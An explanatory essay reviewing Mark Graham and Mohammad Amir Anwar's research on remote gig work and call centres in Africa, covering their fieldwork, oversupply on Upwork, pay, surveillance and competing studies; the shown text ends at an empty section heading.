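# Mark Graham and Mohammad Amir Anwar on the planetary labour market and digital work in Africa

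## The authors, their fieldwork and the kinds of work they studied

Mark Graham and Mohammad Amir Anwar are geographers who study paid work that is sent over the internet. A company in one country might send sound recordings, photographs or customer calls to someone in another country to handle. They have concentrated on workers in Africa, and most of their findings are in two publications. In *The global gig economy*, a 2019 article in the journal *First Monday*, Graham and Anwar proposed that this trade amounts to a "planetary labour market", in which clients can hire almost anywhere while workers stay tied to the place where they live. In *The Digital Continent* (2022), a book on call centres and online freelancing in five African countries, Anwar and Graham argued that digital jobs have reached the continent very unevenly, and that software lets managers supervise workers in close detail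 from a distance.

Graham was Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, when the article came out. He still holds that post, according to the University of Oxford's staff page *Professor Mark Graham*. Anwar took his doctorate in geography at Trinity College Dublin and was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the institute's page *Dr Mohammad Amir Anwar*. He is now Senior Lecturer in African Studies and International Development at the University of Edinburgh, whose own page *Dr Mohammad Amir Anwar* lists digital labour and the political economy of AI among his interests.

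The research came out of Geonet, a five-year project on the information economies of Sub-Saharan Africa. The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded Graham the grant for the project in 2014, as the University of Oxford notes. Graham was principal investigator and Anwar was the full-time researcher. The book reports on one of Geonet's three strands. Fabian Braesemann, a colleague on the project, co-wrote the chapter that maps where the online workers are.

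Graham and Anwar want platform work to change and say so, which matters when they move from reporting what workers told them to arguing for what ought to happen. Fairwork's *Mark Graham* names him as the director of Fairwork, a project that scores labour platforms on how they treat workers. The book's acknowledgments mention the "political engagements" both men have carried out through the project.

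### Jobs as a remedy for unemployment

Geonet ran at a time of great expectations for digital work in Africa, where the need for work was clear. According to figures compiled by Anwar and Graham, official unemployment in South Africa was 32.6 per cent in early 2021, and 59.4 per cent among young people. In Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda the official rate was 10 per cent or less, but it was a poor measure of the need for work, because between 84 and 94 per cent of employment there was informal, so labour law and social protection mostly did not cover it. Many graduates could not find work that matched their training.

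The World Bank wrote in *Africa's Pulse* in 2019 that the continent's digital transformation "would foster economic growth and reduce poverty". In a 2016 report, it had named two ways the internet could bring jobs to poorer countries: offshored services such as call centres, and online freelance work. The Rockefeller Foundation put US$100 million into its Digital Jobs Africa initiative. Kenya's government planned Konza City, a US$14 billion technology zone conceived in 2008, and expected it to create 200,000 jobs. It was still under construction when Graham and Anwar finished their book in 2021.

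Platform companies also promised freedom. Upwork, the largest online freelancing platform, announced in 2018 that location was "a thing of the past", and its chief executive at the time, Stephane Kasriel, had spoken of people building flexible careers on their own terms. Anwar and Graham treat these claims as self-interested advocacy.

A good part of the disagreement is about what counts as a job, even before the question of how many there are. The Rockefeller Foundation counted "any short-term or permanent positions" that use information technology to deliver a product or service, and then described such jobs as formal employment with better wages and long-term stability. A call centre contract may fit that description, but a two-hour transcription task for a stranger in another country does not. Anwar and Graham class most platform work as informal.

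The authors complained that governments had taken up these hopes without evidence about the workers. Researchers on technology and development had mostly studied what phones and computers did for farming, manufacturing or tourism, and had paid less attention to the new digital jobs. The authors asked how this work affects workers' lives and livelihoods.

### What counts as digital labour

Some scholars count unpaid activity on digital media as "digital labour", so that a person posting on a social network is working for its owner. Anwar and Graham define the term more narrowly as "the paid manipulation of digital data by humans" with tools such as phones and computers. Their definition covers transcribing an interview or drawing boxes around the cars in a photograph, but not digging the cobalt for a battery, although they know that Africa supplies a great deal of it. Call centre agents fit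 the definition a little loosely, since they mainly produce conversation. In the book's prologue, Anwar and Graham include them by using a broader phrase about providing digital services.

The book covers two ways of organising digital labour. One is business process outsourcing (BPO), in which a firm contracts out services outside its core business to a specialised firm, at home or abroad. For example, agents in Johannesburg answered some customer queries for Sports Direct, a British sports retailer, in a centre run by an outsourcing company headquartered in Paris. Agents in such centres have an employer and a supervisor, and they work shifts.

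Remote gig work has none of these in the usual form. A worker wins a short job through an online platform, does it on a laptop and sends the result to a client who may be anywhere. The authors interviewed a Nairobi man they call Dabiku, who had trained as a veterinary surgeon but could not make a living at it. His first job on Upwork was to turn an upside-down video the right way up, and he earned US$10 for less than half an hour's work.

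Graham and Anwar separate remote from local gig work and mostly leave out ride-hailing, because only remote work puts people in different countries into direct competition for the same task. Ride-hailing is also gig work, since a platform such as Uber matches a driver and passenger for a single trip, but a driver serving Lagos has to be in the city. A client who wants a video edited can hire someone in Nairobi, Manila or Kyiv, and someone elsewhere for the next job.

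The boundary between outsourcing firms and platforms is much less clear. Workers tag images both through Upwork and at Kenyan BPO companies. The manager of one such company told the authors that staff there cut recordings into ten-minute pieces and transcribed them for a client in India, who had got the work from the United States. Outsourcing firms and platforms differ in how workers are hired and supervised, but the tasks can be identical.

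### How a job runs on Upwork

A client posts a job description with a budget and usually a deadline, and offers either a fixed price or an hourly rate. Freelancers then bid, using up tokens called "connects" with each bid. Upwork gave these out free until May 2019, then charged 15 cents each. According to Upwork's *Register as a freelancer*, newcomers must still buy them for most jobs. The client looks through the bidders' rates, work histories and reviews, may interview one or two by message, and then chooses whom to hire.

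How workers are paid depends on the type of contract. On a fixed-price job, the client's money goes into escrow, a holding account, and Upwork releases it when the client approves the work. On an hourly job, software logs the worker's time and takes screenshots, and the client can check the log before the bill is final. Upwork generally deducts a fee from the worker's earnings.

Afterwards the client leaves a rating. Ratings and other outcomes feed into a "job success score" on the worker's profile, which the next client will see. Upwork explains in general terms what goes into the score, but Anwar and Graham found the system opaque. Newcomers have no score, and more than half of the platform workers in their sample had searched for between a month and a year without winning a contract.

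### Whom they interviewed, and when

The article rests on semi-structured interviews with 65 people who worked through Upwork. The book has 207 participants:

| Group | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Remote gig workers on Upwork | 65 |
| Call and contact centre workers | 67 |
| Managers of BPO firms | 39 |
| Government officials | 14 |
| Trade unions and worker bodies | 10 |
| Industry bodies | 6 |
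| Industry experts | 4 |
| Consulting firm | 1 |
| Staffing agency | 1 |
| **Total** | **207** |

The 65 platform workers in the book are evidently the same 65 as in the article, because the number, the platform and the five countries match, and Dabiku appears in both. The book therefore does not confirm the article's findings with new freelancers. It adds call centre workers, managers and officials, and data on Upwork's workforce that the authors collected from the site in 2018 and 2019.

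Anwar and Graham (2022), in *Book launch! The Digital Continent*, described "a five-year-long field study". Five years is the length of the wider study, which the article dates to 2014–2018. The book dates the fieldwork in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda to between July 2016 and November 2017, about sixteen months. One interview, with an official in Egypt, took place later, by telephone in 2019.

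The authors found it hard to recruit people to interview, especially call centre workers. They first invited freelancers through Upwork, and when some were wary they turned to Facebook and LinkedIn and asked those they had met to introduce others. Most call centre managers refused access, citing confidentiality agreements with clients, and one South African executive allowed four interviews of 20 minutes each. The authors recruited two people by waiting outside offices at lunchtime. LinkedIn and personal introductions worked better. In Kenya, one interview led to ten more with workers at two large Nairobi firms. The 67 call centre workers they interviewed came from 18 firms.

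This indirect method let people who had seen colleagues lose their jobs speak away from their supervisors, and Anwar and Graham report that those who came by introduction talked openly. But people tend to introduce their friends, who may be similar to them. Anwar and Graham tried to offset this by asking for contacts of a different sex, job or background, and they call their findings on gig work "indicative and not representative". They give the same warning in the article, where they say they looked for as much variety as possible in hours, earnings and type of task, and offered selected cases.

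Interviews of this kind can show that a practice exists, how it works and how the people subject to it understand it. For instance, they are good evidence that some clients refuse to pay for finished work, but they can't be used to measure how often this happens across Africa. The authors also did not follow a comparison group of similar people who never took up digital work, so when an interviewee says that the job raised her income, she is relying on her own estimate of what she would otherwise have earned. That estimate may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a measured difference.

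The sample also leans towards people who had done fairly well. Of the 65 Upwork workers, 40 had earned more than US$1,000 on the platform and 54 had at least a first degree. Only about 6 per cent of all Africans registered there had ever earned a dollar. The sample therefore mostly misses those who signed up, bid for months and gave up, and the interviewees' earnings are likely to be far above a typical registrant's. So the complaints about pay and hours come largely from people who had done better on the platform than most.

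The evidence on AI data work, the labelling and checking of material for machine-learning systems, comes from only part of the sample of 207. The book lists 18 of its 67 call centre workers under "data manipulation", which covers both annotating images and writing web content. Some of the Upwork freelancers had also tagged images, but the book doesn't count them separately.

Anwar and Graham chose countries that had both outsourcing firms and platform workers. They acknowledge that these countries are largely English-speaking and more prosperous than some of their neighbours. Their reason is that American clients drive much of the digital economy. The five countries held about 40 per cent of the African profiles on Upwork. The sample includes no workers from Egypt, which had 44,270 of the roughly 120,000 African profiles in June 2019, more than twice as many as Kenya. It also leaves out Morocco,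 Tunisia and Algeria, which together had almost 20,000. The findings on platform work are best read as an account of English-speaking Africa south of the Sahara in 2016 and 2017, before the pandemic pushed office work online and before language models could draft articles on request.

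## What a planetary labour market is, and whom it favours

The 2019 article is mainly an argument about what a labour market is. Graham and Anwar call it "largely conceptual" and use their interviews as illustrations. They republished it in 2023, under the same title, as a chapter of the *Handbook of Research on the Global Political Economy of Work*.

### From the hiring fair to the platform

In Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* (1874), farm workers who need a job stand about in a market town while farmers look them over. The sociologist Ralph Fevre used this hiring fair in a 1992 book to identify five things that happen in any labour market: employers find out which workers are available, workers find out which jobs are available, employers check the workers, workers check the employers, and the two sides make each other offers. Fevre thought that a labour market didn't need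 a fixed time and place, but that it had to happen at some time and place for anyone to use it.

Graham and Anwar claim that all five now happen online between people who never meet, and that clients have the advantage at every step. A client on Upwork can find a worker on another continent within minutes. Adele, who did data entry in South Africa, had to bid against people in the Philippines and India who asked for less than a dollar. "I was angry because they bid too little," she told them.

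Workers also see far more jobs than their own city could offer, but they may learn very little about them. One advertisement in the article describes the work only as "repetitive". Eidi, a data entry worker in Kenya, had spent more than a year on one project without knowing who the client was. She knew only her line manager, who was in Uganda.

Newcomers have no reviews to show clients who check the bidders, and some clients take advantage of this. Adele once worked for less than a dollar an hour, usually eight hours a day for about a week, to get a good review.

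A worker can usually see the client's country and feedback score, and whether the platform has verified the client's payment method, but often can't tell what business the work is for. Kobi, in Ghana, sorted 5,000 questions by subject for an American client and could only guess that they were for a tutoring website. Graham and Anwar point out that workers who don't know which industry they are working in can hardly offer what they have learned to another employer in it.

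The last step is the bargain between worker and client. Quinn, also in Ghana, logged 40 hours, worth US$400, editing a book for an American client, who paid her US$200. She had complained to the platform several times and was still waiting for the rest at the time of her interview. Workers generally assumed that their own country's regulators could do little about a client abroad.

Hardy's farm workers may not have known much about the farmers either, and Graham and Anwar accept that ordinary labour markets also favour some people over others. But they think workers' loss of control over space is new.

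### A market that uses geography

The geographer Doreen Massey treated space as a product of people's relations, where others had treated it as a surface on which those relations take place. People hold unequal positions in these relations: some set money, goods and other people moving, some are on the receiving end of that movement, and some, Massey wrote, are "effectively imprisoned by it". Graham and Anwar apply this to platforms, where a client and a worker are together, in a sense, for the length of a job. Afterwards the client can look for the next worker in any country, while the worker still has to make a living in the same town.

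Graham and Anwar argue that geography matters as much as ever, and that the planetary market "exists to take advantage of it". If wages and rents were the same in Nairobi and New York, an American client would have much less reason to hire in Nairobi. They are replying to the journalist Thomas Friedman, who predicted in *The World Is Flat* (2005) that people would share work "without regard to geography".

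They are more sympathetic to the geographer Andrew Jones, whose 2008 "global work" thesis is that relations with distant people and things increasingly make up all work, even work that looks local. But Jones was writing about how work is connected, while Graham and Anwar want to explain how an employer and a worker in different countries come together temporarily and agree on a deal.

In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023) found that pay on one large platform depended heavily on where the worker lived, which it should not have done if Friedman were right. They used the profiles of about 100,000 workers, collected in 2019 and 2020. Indian workers earned on average a third of what American workers did. The worker's country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in pay, more than occupation, test scores, ratings and everything else they measured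 combined. The client's country accounted for 0.04 per cent.

These gaps are still much smaller than the gaps in national income. The estimates of Brinatti and colleagues imply that a worker in a country whose income per head is a tenth of America's would earn about 40 per cent less on the platform than a similar American.

Brinatti and colleagues used changes in exchange rates to test whether the better-paid workers simply have skills that don't appear in their profiles. When a currency lost 10 per cent against the dollar, workers living where it was used went on to earn about 2 per cent less in dollars. A fall in the currency doesn't make anyone worse at the job, but it lowers the dollar value of local wages, and so the least that a worker there will accept. Graham and Anwar had no such measurement in 2019, but it is good evidence for their view that the terms of work still depend on where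 workers live.

Attracting the work takes more than low wages. In *The global polarisation of remote work* (2022), Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, including Graham, mapped 1.8 million platform jobs from 2013 to 2020. The jobs went mostly to places with schooling, good internet connections and an established IT industry, and few went to the poorest places. Workers in India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh did more than half of the jobs. In poorer countries, the region around the capital got on average more than 15 times as many jobs per head as other regions.

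*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 2019 on Freelancer.com, another large platform, where most employers were in rich countries and 28 per cent of the freelancers were in India. "Planetary" therefore describes how widely a client can look for workers, while the work itself goes to rather few places.

Clients' prejudices also matter. For *Digital labour and development* (2017), an earlier study of platform workers in Africa and South-east Asia, Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta interviewed William, a writer in Nairobi. Many of his clients believed he was in Australia, and he thought he would get no work otherwise. Kenyan freelancers were still describing the problem to Latif in 2024 (*Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, 2026). One of them, Elijah, said that if he kept the same skills and ratings but changed his location to the United States, better jobs would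 appear.

### Six ways in which workers lose power

Graham and Anwar distinguish between two sources of strength. Workers have structural power from their position in the economy, for example because their skills are scarce. They gain associational power by organising together. The authors take from the sociologist Beverly Silver the point that factories brought workers under one roof, where they could stop production, but that owners could later move the factories elsewhere. Platform workers lack the roof, and their jobs are even easier to move. Graham and Anwar list six ways in which this weakens them:

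1. Far more people want digital jobs than there are jobs, and the authors say that most of the newcomers are from poorer parts of the world.
2. Clients can easily replace a worker, because they can send the job to another country and the worker can't follow it.
3. Workers deal with one another mostly as competitors. They have few places to meet, and platforms let them find out little about each other.
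4. Workers often can't see who is using their work or for what, so they have trouble moving on to better-paid parts of the business.
5. They have little say over their conditions, since the platform is private property and they own no part of it.
6. Labour law rarely protects them, because the market extends beyond any one country's jurisdiction and platforms and clients largely set the rules.

The claim about competition needs some qualification, because the authors themselves met groups of two or three freelancers in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya who worked closely together. Latif found busy networks of Kenyan freelancers who passed on skills and job leads, but little interest in bargaining with platforms. "It is something that I am not looking for," one said of unions. Latif suggests that highly rated workers have less reason to organise because they can already get better terms for themselves.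 If Latif is right, associational power would remain weak even on platforms that made it easy for workers to find each other.

### Measuring the oversupply

Graham and Anwar tried to measure the excess of workers. On 24 October 2018 they counted the searchable profiles on Upwork in several countries, then counted how many belonged to people who had worked at least one hour and earned at least US$1.

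| Country | Profiles | Profiles with any earnings | Oversupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 581,717 | 23,845 | 95.9% |
| Philippines | 164,757 | 18,869 | 88.5% |
| United Kingdom | 56,644 | 2,924 | 94.8% |
| South Africa | 12,723 | 593 | 95.3% |

In South Africa, 12,130 of the 12,723 profiles (95.3 per cent) had no earnings. Graham and Anwar estimate that under 7 per cent of registered people worldwide ever get a job.

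They warn against reading too much into the exact percentages. Many people may open a profile with no intention of looking for work, which would make the oversupply look too large. But platforms have at times limited sign-ups from some countries, so some people who want work may not be counted. Brinatti and colleagues also thought that a large fraction of the profiles on the platform they studied were "ghost accounts", since opening an account is easy and free.

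Idle profiles can't explain all of it. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas used a large platform's records for January 2008 to June 2010 and counted only people who had applied for jobs. Clients hired 8 per cent of these 192,627 people, who had made an average of 23 applications each. In a typical month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs and clients hired 1,100. Most of the jobs also went unfilled. A posting on a platform is often only an enquiry, and the client may decide to hire nobody.

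Graham and Anwar's table is hard to reconcile with their statement that the oversupply comes mainly from poorer people. Of the four countries, the United States has the highest percentage of unsuccessful profiles and by far the largest number, while the Philippines has the lowest percentage. Many of the American profiles may belong to people with other jobs who never tried very hard, but the table doesn't show whether they do.

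### Three workers, and how far the concept fits

A transcriber on Upwork is a clear example of a worker in a planetary labour market. She finds the job, the client vets her, and they agree on a price, all online. In Brinatti and colleagues' data, the client and worker were in different countries for 87 per cent of jobs.

Bad conditions and foreign ownership are not enough to make a labour market planetary. A ride-hailing driver in Lagos may have many of the same complaints as workers in a planetary market, such as ratings and a platform owned on another continent, but competes only with other drivers in the city.

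The hard case is a Kenyan who transcribes recordings at a BPO firm in Nairobi for a client in the United States. The client chooses the firm, which then chooses the worker, and only the contract between the two companies crosses a border. By Fevre's test, she is in a local labour market because she hears of the job, has the interview and agrees on her wage in Nairobi.

The distinction matters to people looking for work. Graham and colleagues interviewed Jean, a woman in Manila who had applied to BPO firms for seven years without getting an interview, which she attributed to her lack of a degree. In 2012 she got transcription work through a platform, whose clients evidently had different entry requirements from the local firms.

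But the Nairobi employee still faces foreign competition. If the American client moves its contract to a firm in another country, she may lose her job to people she never competed with directly. She is replaceable in much the same way as the freelancer, and may know as little about what her work is for. Unlike the freelancer, she has colleagues in the same building and an employer in the same country, whom she can in principle take to court. Most of the six losses apply to her only in part.

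Graham and Anwar do not examine such a case in their 2019 article, because they took platforms as their example. They suggest in a note that the workplace might be planetary as well as the labour market, but leave the idea for another paper. The subtitle of Anwar and Graham's book, *Placing Africa in Planetary Networks of Work*, describes the BPO employee's situation better. More exactly, she works in a planetary market for services but was looking for work in a Kenyan labour market. The same distinction applies to part of the AI industry. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes growing evidence that some data workers get their jobs outside the open online markets.

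### One market or many

Even on a platform, a data entry worker has little hope of winning a software job, so this may not be a single market. Braesemann and colleagues write that it is "not just one market, but many: one market per occupation". Computing jobs in their data paid about US$16 to US$17 an hour on average, while clerical jobs and jobs that mostly involve talking paid US$6 to US$9. The best-paid occupation was paralegal, which requires knowledge of the law in the client's country.

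Graham and Anwar had allowed for such divisions, noting that race, gender and class also divide national labour markets and that these divisions carry over to platforms. By October 2018, 104 South Africans on one platform had worked 1,000 hours and earned US$10,000, and all but seven of them were white.

A single market can have many prices if they move together. Brinatti and colleagues found that when the pay of a worker's competitors, most of them in other countries, rose or fell by 10 per cent, the worker's own pay moved about 7 per cent in the same direction. That is strong evidence that workers in different countries compete within a line of work, so the plural, "planetary labour markets", would be the better term.

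Braesemann and colleagues found that pay varied more between occupations than between countries, while Brinatti and colleagues found that the worker's country mattered most. The two groups used different samples and measured the variation differently, and whether occupation or country matters more is still unsettled.

### Whether pay races to the bottom

Graham and Anwar fear a "global race to the bottom", in which competition keeps pushing pay and conditions down. Graham and colleagues interviewed workers whose pay had fallen in this way. Tala, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, lowered her hourly rate from US$8 to US$4 and then to US$3.50 because she couldn't find enough work. Kim-Ly, in Vietnam, left a bank for a data entry job that paid US$8 an hour, four times her old salary. The client cut the rate to US$6 and then ended the contract, and she took another job at US$4.

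In the same study, Graham and colleagues contrast "labour arbitrage", in which clients buy labour wherever it is cheapest, with "skill arbitrage", in which workers sell their skills to whoever pays most. Arvin, a former university lecturer in Manila, started on a platform at US$4 an hour and was earning almost three times his previous salary for 25 to 30 hours a week.

Braesemann and colleagues found that jobs with more applicants paid less. They also describe how competition could start to push pay down, because newcomers without reviews have to undercut others to get their first job. However, their comparison is between occupations, so it doesn't show that pay in any of them fell over time.

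Stanton and Thomas offer the most serious evidence against a race to the bottom. They estimated that each hour of work produced a surplus of US$4.24, which is how much better off the two sides were in total than if they had made no deal. Workers got US$1.97 of this, or about 46 per cent. If competition had pushed workers down to the least they would accept, their share would have been close to zero.

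They give two reasons why it did not. Clients considered only 18 applicants on average, mostly the early ones, and didn't see them as interchangeable. When clients hired, they picked from the cheapest tenth of bidders only slightly more than a tenth of the time.

There are several reasons not to take this as a picture of a fair market:

- The main data are from 2008 to 2010. A survey in 2023 gave similar results, but it covered 113 workers, all of whom had already found work on the platform.
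- The total leaves out the platform's own fee, about US$1.14 an hour. If all of that were profit, the workers' share would be nearer 37 per cent.
- Applying takes time, mostly for nothing. Once Stanton and Thomas subtracted the cost of all the applications, workers' total gain over the period fell from US$4.52 million to US$2.05 million. Clients' gain also fell steeply once their search costs came off.

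A worker's surplus also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn a dollar an hour locally and gets two on a platform has gained a lot but is still badly paid. Stanton and Thomas have a good case against the strict version of the race to the bottom, in which oversupply leaves workers with no gain. But their results are compatible with low pay, and with clients being able to leave more easily than workers can.

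### Bad jobs and no jobs

Kim-Ly's last rate was half her first, but if she kept the same hours it would still have paid about twice what the bank did. Many people would say she was right to leave the bank. Graham and Anwar concede much of this in an endnote, where they write that the biggest problem for many people is exclusion from these jobs rather than the quality of the jobs. They add that "bad jobs are better than no jobs", but that this is no reason to stop asking why the jobs are bad.

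The note would be better in the body of the article, because it changes what the six losses mean. They are losses compared with a secure job under good labour laws, which many of the people in the study had little chance of getting. Latif, who surveyed 52 experienced Kenyan freelancers and interviewed 20 of them in 2024, calls their platform work an "adequacy bridge" because it is unstable and incomplete but better than what was on offer locally. One of them, Clara, said an office job would pay her 40,000 shillings for ten-hour days when her rent alone was 25,000, and that an employer could dismiss her as suddenly as a client could.

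The drawbacks were long hours and little security. The workers averaged 38.8 hours of paid work a week and another 19.7 hours of unpaid work, such as searching for jobs and writing proposals, although half reported ten or fewer unpaid hours. They rated the consistency of their income at 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Latif follows the economist Amartya Sen in warning that people with few options may report being satisfied with very little, so a preference for platform work reflects the quality of local jobs as much as that of the platform.

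Richard Heeks, who studies digital technology and development, calls this position "adverse digital incorporation". *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (2026) summarises it as being included in a digital system on terms that let others, who are better placed, keep more than their fair share of the value. Clara can be in this position even if she is better off than she was in an office.

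## What The Digital Continent found about jobs and workers

Few Africans have the choice Clara had between working in an office and working on a platform. Anwar and Graham found in *The Digital Continent* that digital jobs had reached only a handful of African countries in any number.

### Where the online work goes

In June 2019, Africans had 5.2 per cent of Upwork's 2.3 million searchable profiles, fewer than people in the Philippines alone. Seven countries (Egypt, Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria, Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria) accounted for 92 per cent of the African profiles. Ghana and Uganda, where Anwar and Graham also did interviews, had about 3,100 between them.

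Most profiles have no recorded earnings, so the number of profiles is a poor measure of work. Africa's share falls to 3.6 per cent when only profiles with earnings are counted. That is 7,024 profiles, compared with 24,339 in the Philippines.

Africans were also rare among the better-paid workers. In November 2018, Anwar and Graham, working with Braesemann, sorted Upwork's workers by hourly rate and total earnings. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together made up less than 15 per cent of the workforce, and even less of the groups with high rates or high earnings. India and the Philippines had the largest shares of workers who had earned over US$1,000, but mostly at low hourly rates. Rates of US$30 and above went mainly to people in rich countries. The type of work may partly explain this, since most African countries had fewer people in computing than in administrative support, while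 India had more.

Anwar and Graham exaggerate slightly when they call Africa "basically absent" from the top groups. The South Africans who had done best there, nearly all of them white, had each earned more than US$10,000. Anwar and Graham attribute the racial gap to the better schooling and greater wealth that apartheid left to white South Africans.

South African women seem to have been more likely than men to earn money. Anwar and Graham ran facial-recognition software on about 3,500 South African profile photographs, and it classed 54 per cent of the users as men. But women made up 54 per cent of those with any earnings and 56 per cent of those who had earned over US$10,000. Inferring gender from photographs is a rough method, though the software's confidence scores were fairly high.

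Given these figures, the title *The Digital Continent* is rather misleading. Anwar and Graham go further in the prologue, where they say that all of today's most advanced digital technologies, from search engines to driverless cars, are "made in Africa". They do not estimate how much of the work Africans do, but in the first chapter they say plainly that the digital economy is not yet widespread on the continent. The two statements are compatible, because a small workforce can contribute to many products, but a reader who saw only the cover would expect a much larger workforce.

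### Why some call centres leave

South Africa pays companies to bring in call centre work. Under a scheme the government launched in London in 2018, a firm that creates at least 50 jobs serving foreign customers within three years can get US$9,375 for each entry-level job, spread over five years. Firms that create more than 500 such jobs and keep them for five years get a further 20 per cent. Officials also travel with the industry's trade body to Britain, the United States and Australia to look for clients. Even so, most South African call centres serve South African customers.

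The other four countries have much smaller industries, mostly in or around their largest cities. Anwar and Graham put together these figures from interviews, reports and visits to offices:

| Country | Firms | Jobs | Main customers | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 91 | 236,000 | Domestic and foreign, especially British | From simple calls to skilled services |
| Kenya | 10 | 2,500 | Local and regional; some Indian and American work | Transcription, digitising, image tagging |
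| Nigeria | 14 | No figure | Local; some Indian and American work | Customer service, sales, digitising |
| Ghana | 12 | 3,500 | Local; formerly American | Customer service, transcription |
| Uganda | 24 | 4,000 | Local and regional; some American work | Customer service, digitising, image tagging |

The numbers are rough, because Ghana's job figure dates from 2012 and some of the counts may include other IT services. But the gap between South Africa and the other countries is far too large for these problems to explain.

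It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the subsidies, because South Africa also has better infrastructure, about 150,000 new graduates a year and a currency that had lost much of its value. One executive, whose company charged clients in pounds and paid wages in rand, called this "a dream". Kenya and Ghana had also tried incentives. Kenya subsidised internet bandwidth for outsourcing firms in 2007 and 2008, and Ghana set up a technology park at Tema, which had a single tenant when Anwar and Graham visited in 2017.

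Anwar and Graham distinguish two ways a region can be tied to foreign companies. In "strategic coupling", which they see in South Africa, both sides have something the other needs and work together to get it. In "structural coupling", which they see in the other four countries, companies come for cheap labour and have most of the power.

Companies in a structural coupling can leave easily. Labour makes up as much as 60 per cent of an outsourcing firm's running costs, so a client has good reason to move simple work when it finds lower wages or better-trained people elsewhere. The local supplier has usually paid for the building and equipment, so the client loses little by leaving. Affiliated Computer Services, an American company, started work in Ghana in 2000 and left in 2013. KenCall, a Nairobi firm, won an award in 2008 as the best call centre outside Europe, but when Anwar and Graham visited,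 it had closed and had unpaid debts.

Many firms in Kenya and Uganda got their foreign work through American intermediaries, often on short contracts. In 2014 one large East African company bypassed the intermediaries by opening an office in California and approaching the clients itself. It won long-term contracts from two of the biggest American corporations. According to its director, the clients were surprised at how much less it charged than the intermediary. Few local firms could afford to do the same. Even the certificates that some American clients require can cost a South African firm a million rand, or almost US$75,000.

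### How managers measure the work

Anwar and Graham use "digital Taylorism", a phrase they take from *The Economist*, to describe managers' intensive use of software to watch workers and control how they work. The term refers to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who wanted managers to break every job into small tasks, work out the best way of doing each and make sure workers followed it.

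Call centres are the clearest case. Rushd, an agent in Lagos, phoned people who had let their television subscriptions lapse. Software dialled the numbers and connected Rushd only after the customer had answered. A script covered the greeting, the answers to about ten common problems and the goodbye. Quality officers listened in and called agents downstairs for departing from the script.

The software also times the calls. Most centres in the study set a target of between 120 and 180 seconds for the average call. Obiajulu, also in Lagos, took about 150 calls a day with a target of 180 seconds. If every call had lasted that long, they would have filled seven and a half hours. Very short calls could count against him too, because they suggested he hadn't talked to the customer enough. Eliza, in Accra, had 120 seconds per call and often had to write up one customer's complaint while talking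 to the next.

Screens in the office show how many calls each agent has answered and how long their breaks have been. Supervisors also score recorded calls, and at Akuwele's centre in Accra the usual mark was 86 per cent or above. An agent with bad scores can lose part of their salary or their job. Ash, an agent in South Africa, said a single 15-minute call could ruin her average for the day.

Upwork's clients also control workers through screenshots and deadlines. On hourly jobs, a worker whose screenshot shows a game or a social media page may not get paid for that time, although some freelancers like the screenshots because they help guarantee payment. On fixed-price jobs, clients rely mainly on the deadline. Kenyangi, a transcriber in Kampala, spent about ten hours subtitling a film for an American client and didn't finish in time. She was paid nothing, though the client received the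 part she had done.

Ratings have a slower effect. Workers know that future clients will see a bad rating, so they put up with short deadlines and late nights. Dabiku, the trained vet from Nairobi, worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, when he joined the platform in 2012. He went to bed at three or four in the morning and developed migraines.

Sigurd Oppegaard, who studies platform workers in Norway's transport industry, doubts that "Taylorism" is the right word for what platforms do. In *The promise and peril of the digital economy* (Africa Is a Country, 2022), he points out that Taylor told workers how to do each task, while platforms usually let them choose when to work, which jobs to take and how to do them, partly to avoid counting as employers. Platforms then use ratings to punish poor results and may remove workers whose scores fall too low. Oppegaard considers the freedom platforms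 give workers to be one way of controlling them.

Oppegaard is right about much of Upwork. Kenyangi could write her subtitles at any hour, and the client's power lay in refusing to pay when they were late. Rushd's script, however, is very traditional Taylorism. Anwar and Graham partly anticipate the objection. They say that digital Taylorism combines software with older forms of management, and they even list "algorithmic management" as a source of workers' freedom. But they use one term for two rather different systems, and it fits the call centres much better than Upwork.

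Oppegaard also writes in Africa Is a Country that the workers in the book strikingly resemble those he interviewed in Oslo, who had the same mixed feelings about their jobs. If so, some of what the book reports probably results from how platforms are designed, and would be true almost anywhere.

### What call centres pay

Anwar and Graham give the lowest and highest monthly salaries they found for call centre agents, from interviews and other sources:

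| Country | Lowest | Highest | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | US$300 | US$1,128 | US$1.20 an hour |
| Kenya | US$186 | US$465 | US$192 a month |
| Uganda | US$150 | No figure | None set |
| Nigeria | US$103 | US$220 | US$47 a month |
| Ghana | US$60 | US$112 | US$1.50 a day |

These salaries are extremes and a poor guide to average pay. They are converted at market exchange rates, but elsewhere the book adjusts for local prices and gives the lowest South African salary as US$860. The highest salary belonged to Mwenga, who worked in a large bank's in-house call centre. In-house centres generally paid more than outsourcing firms.

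The lowest Kenyan salary is slightly below the legal minimum for telephone operators. But that minimum comes from a 2018 regulation, which postdates the interviews and doesn't mention call centre agents.

Outsourcing can lower pay, as one Kenyan case shows. In about 2013, the mobile network Airtel handed its customer service over to ISON, an outsourcing company. An agent who had been earning 35,000 shillings a month told Anwar and Graham that ISON gave workers new contracts starting at 20,000, a cut of more than 40 per cent. An ISON executive said anonymously that the company couldn't cut everyone's pay at once, so it hired new people at 20,000, which let the better-paid agents know that their jobs were at risk. This is some of the strongest evidence in the book, because a manager and a worker tell much the same story. ISON could cut pay because its workers had few other jobs to go to, and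 surveillance had little to do with it.

### Kenyangi and Kenneth

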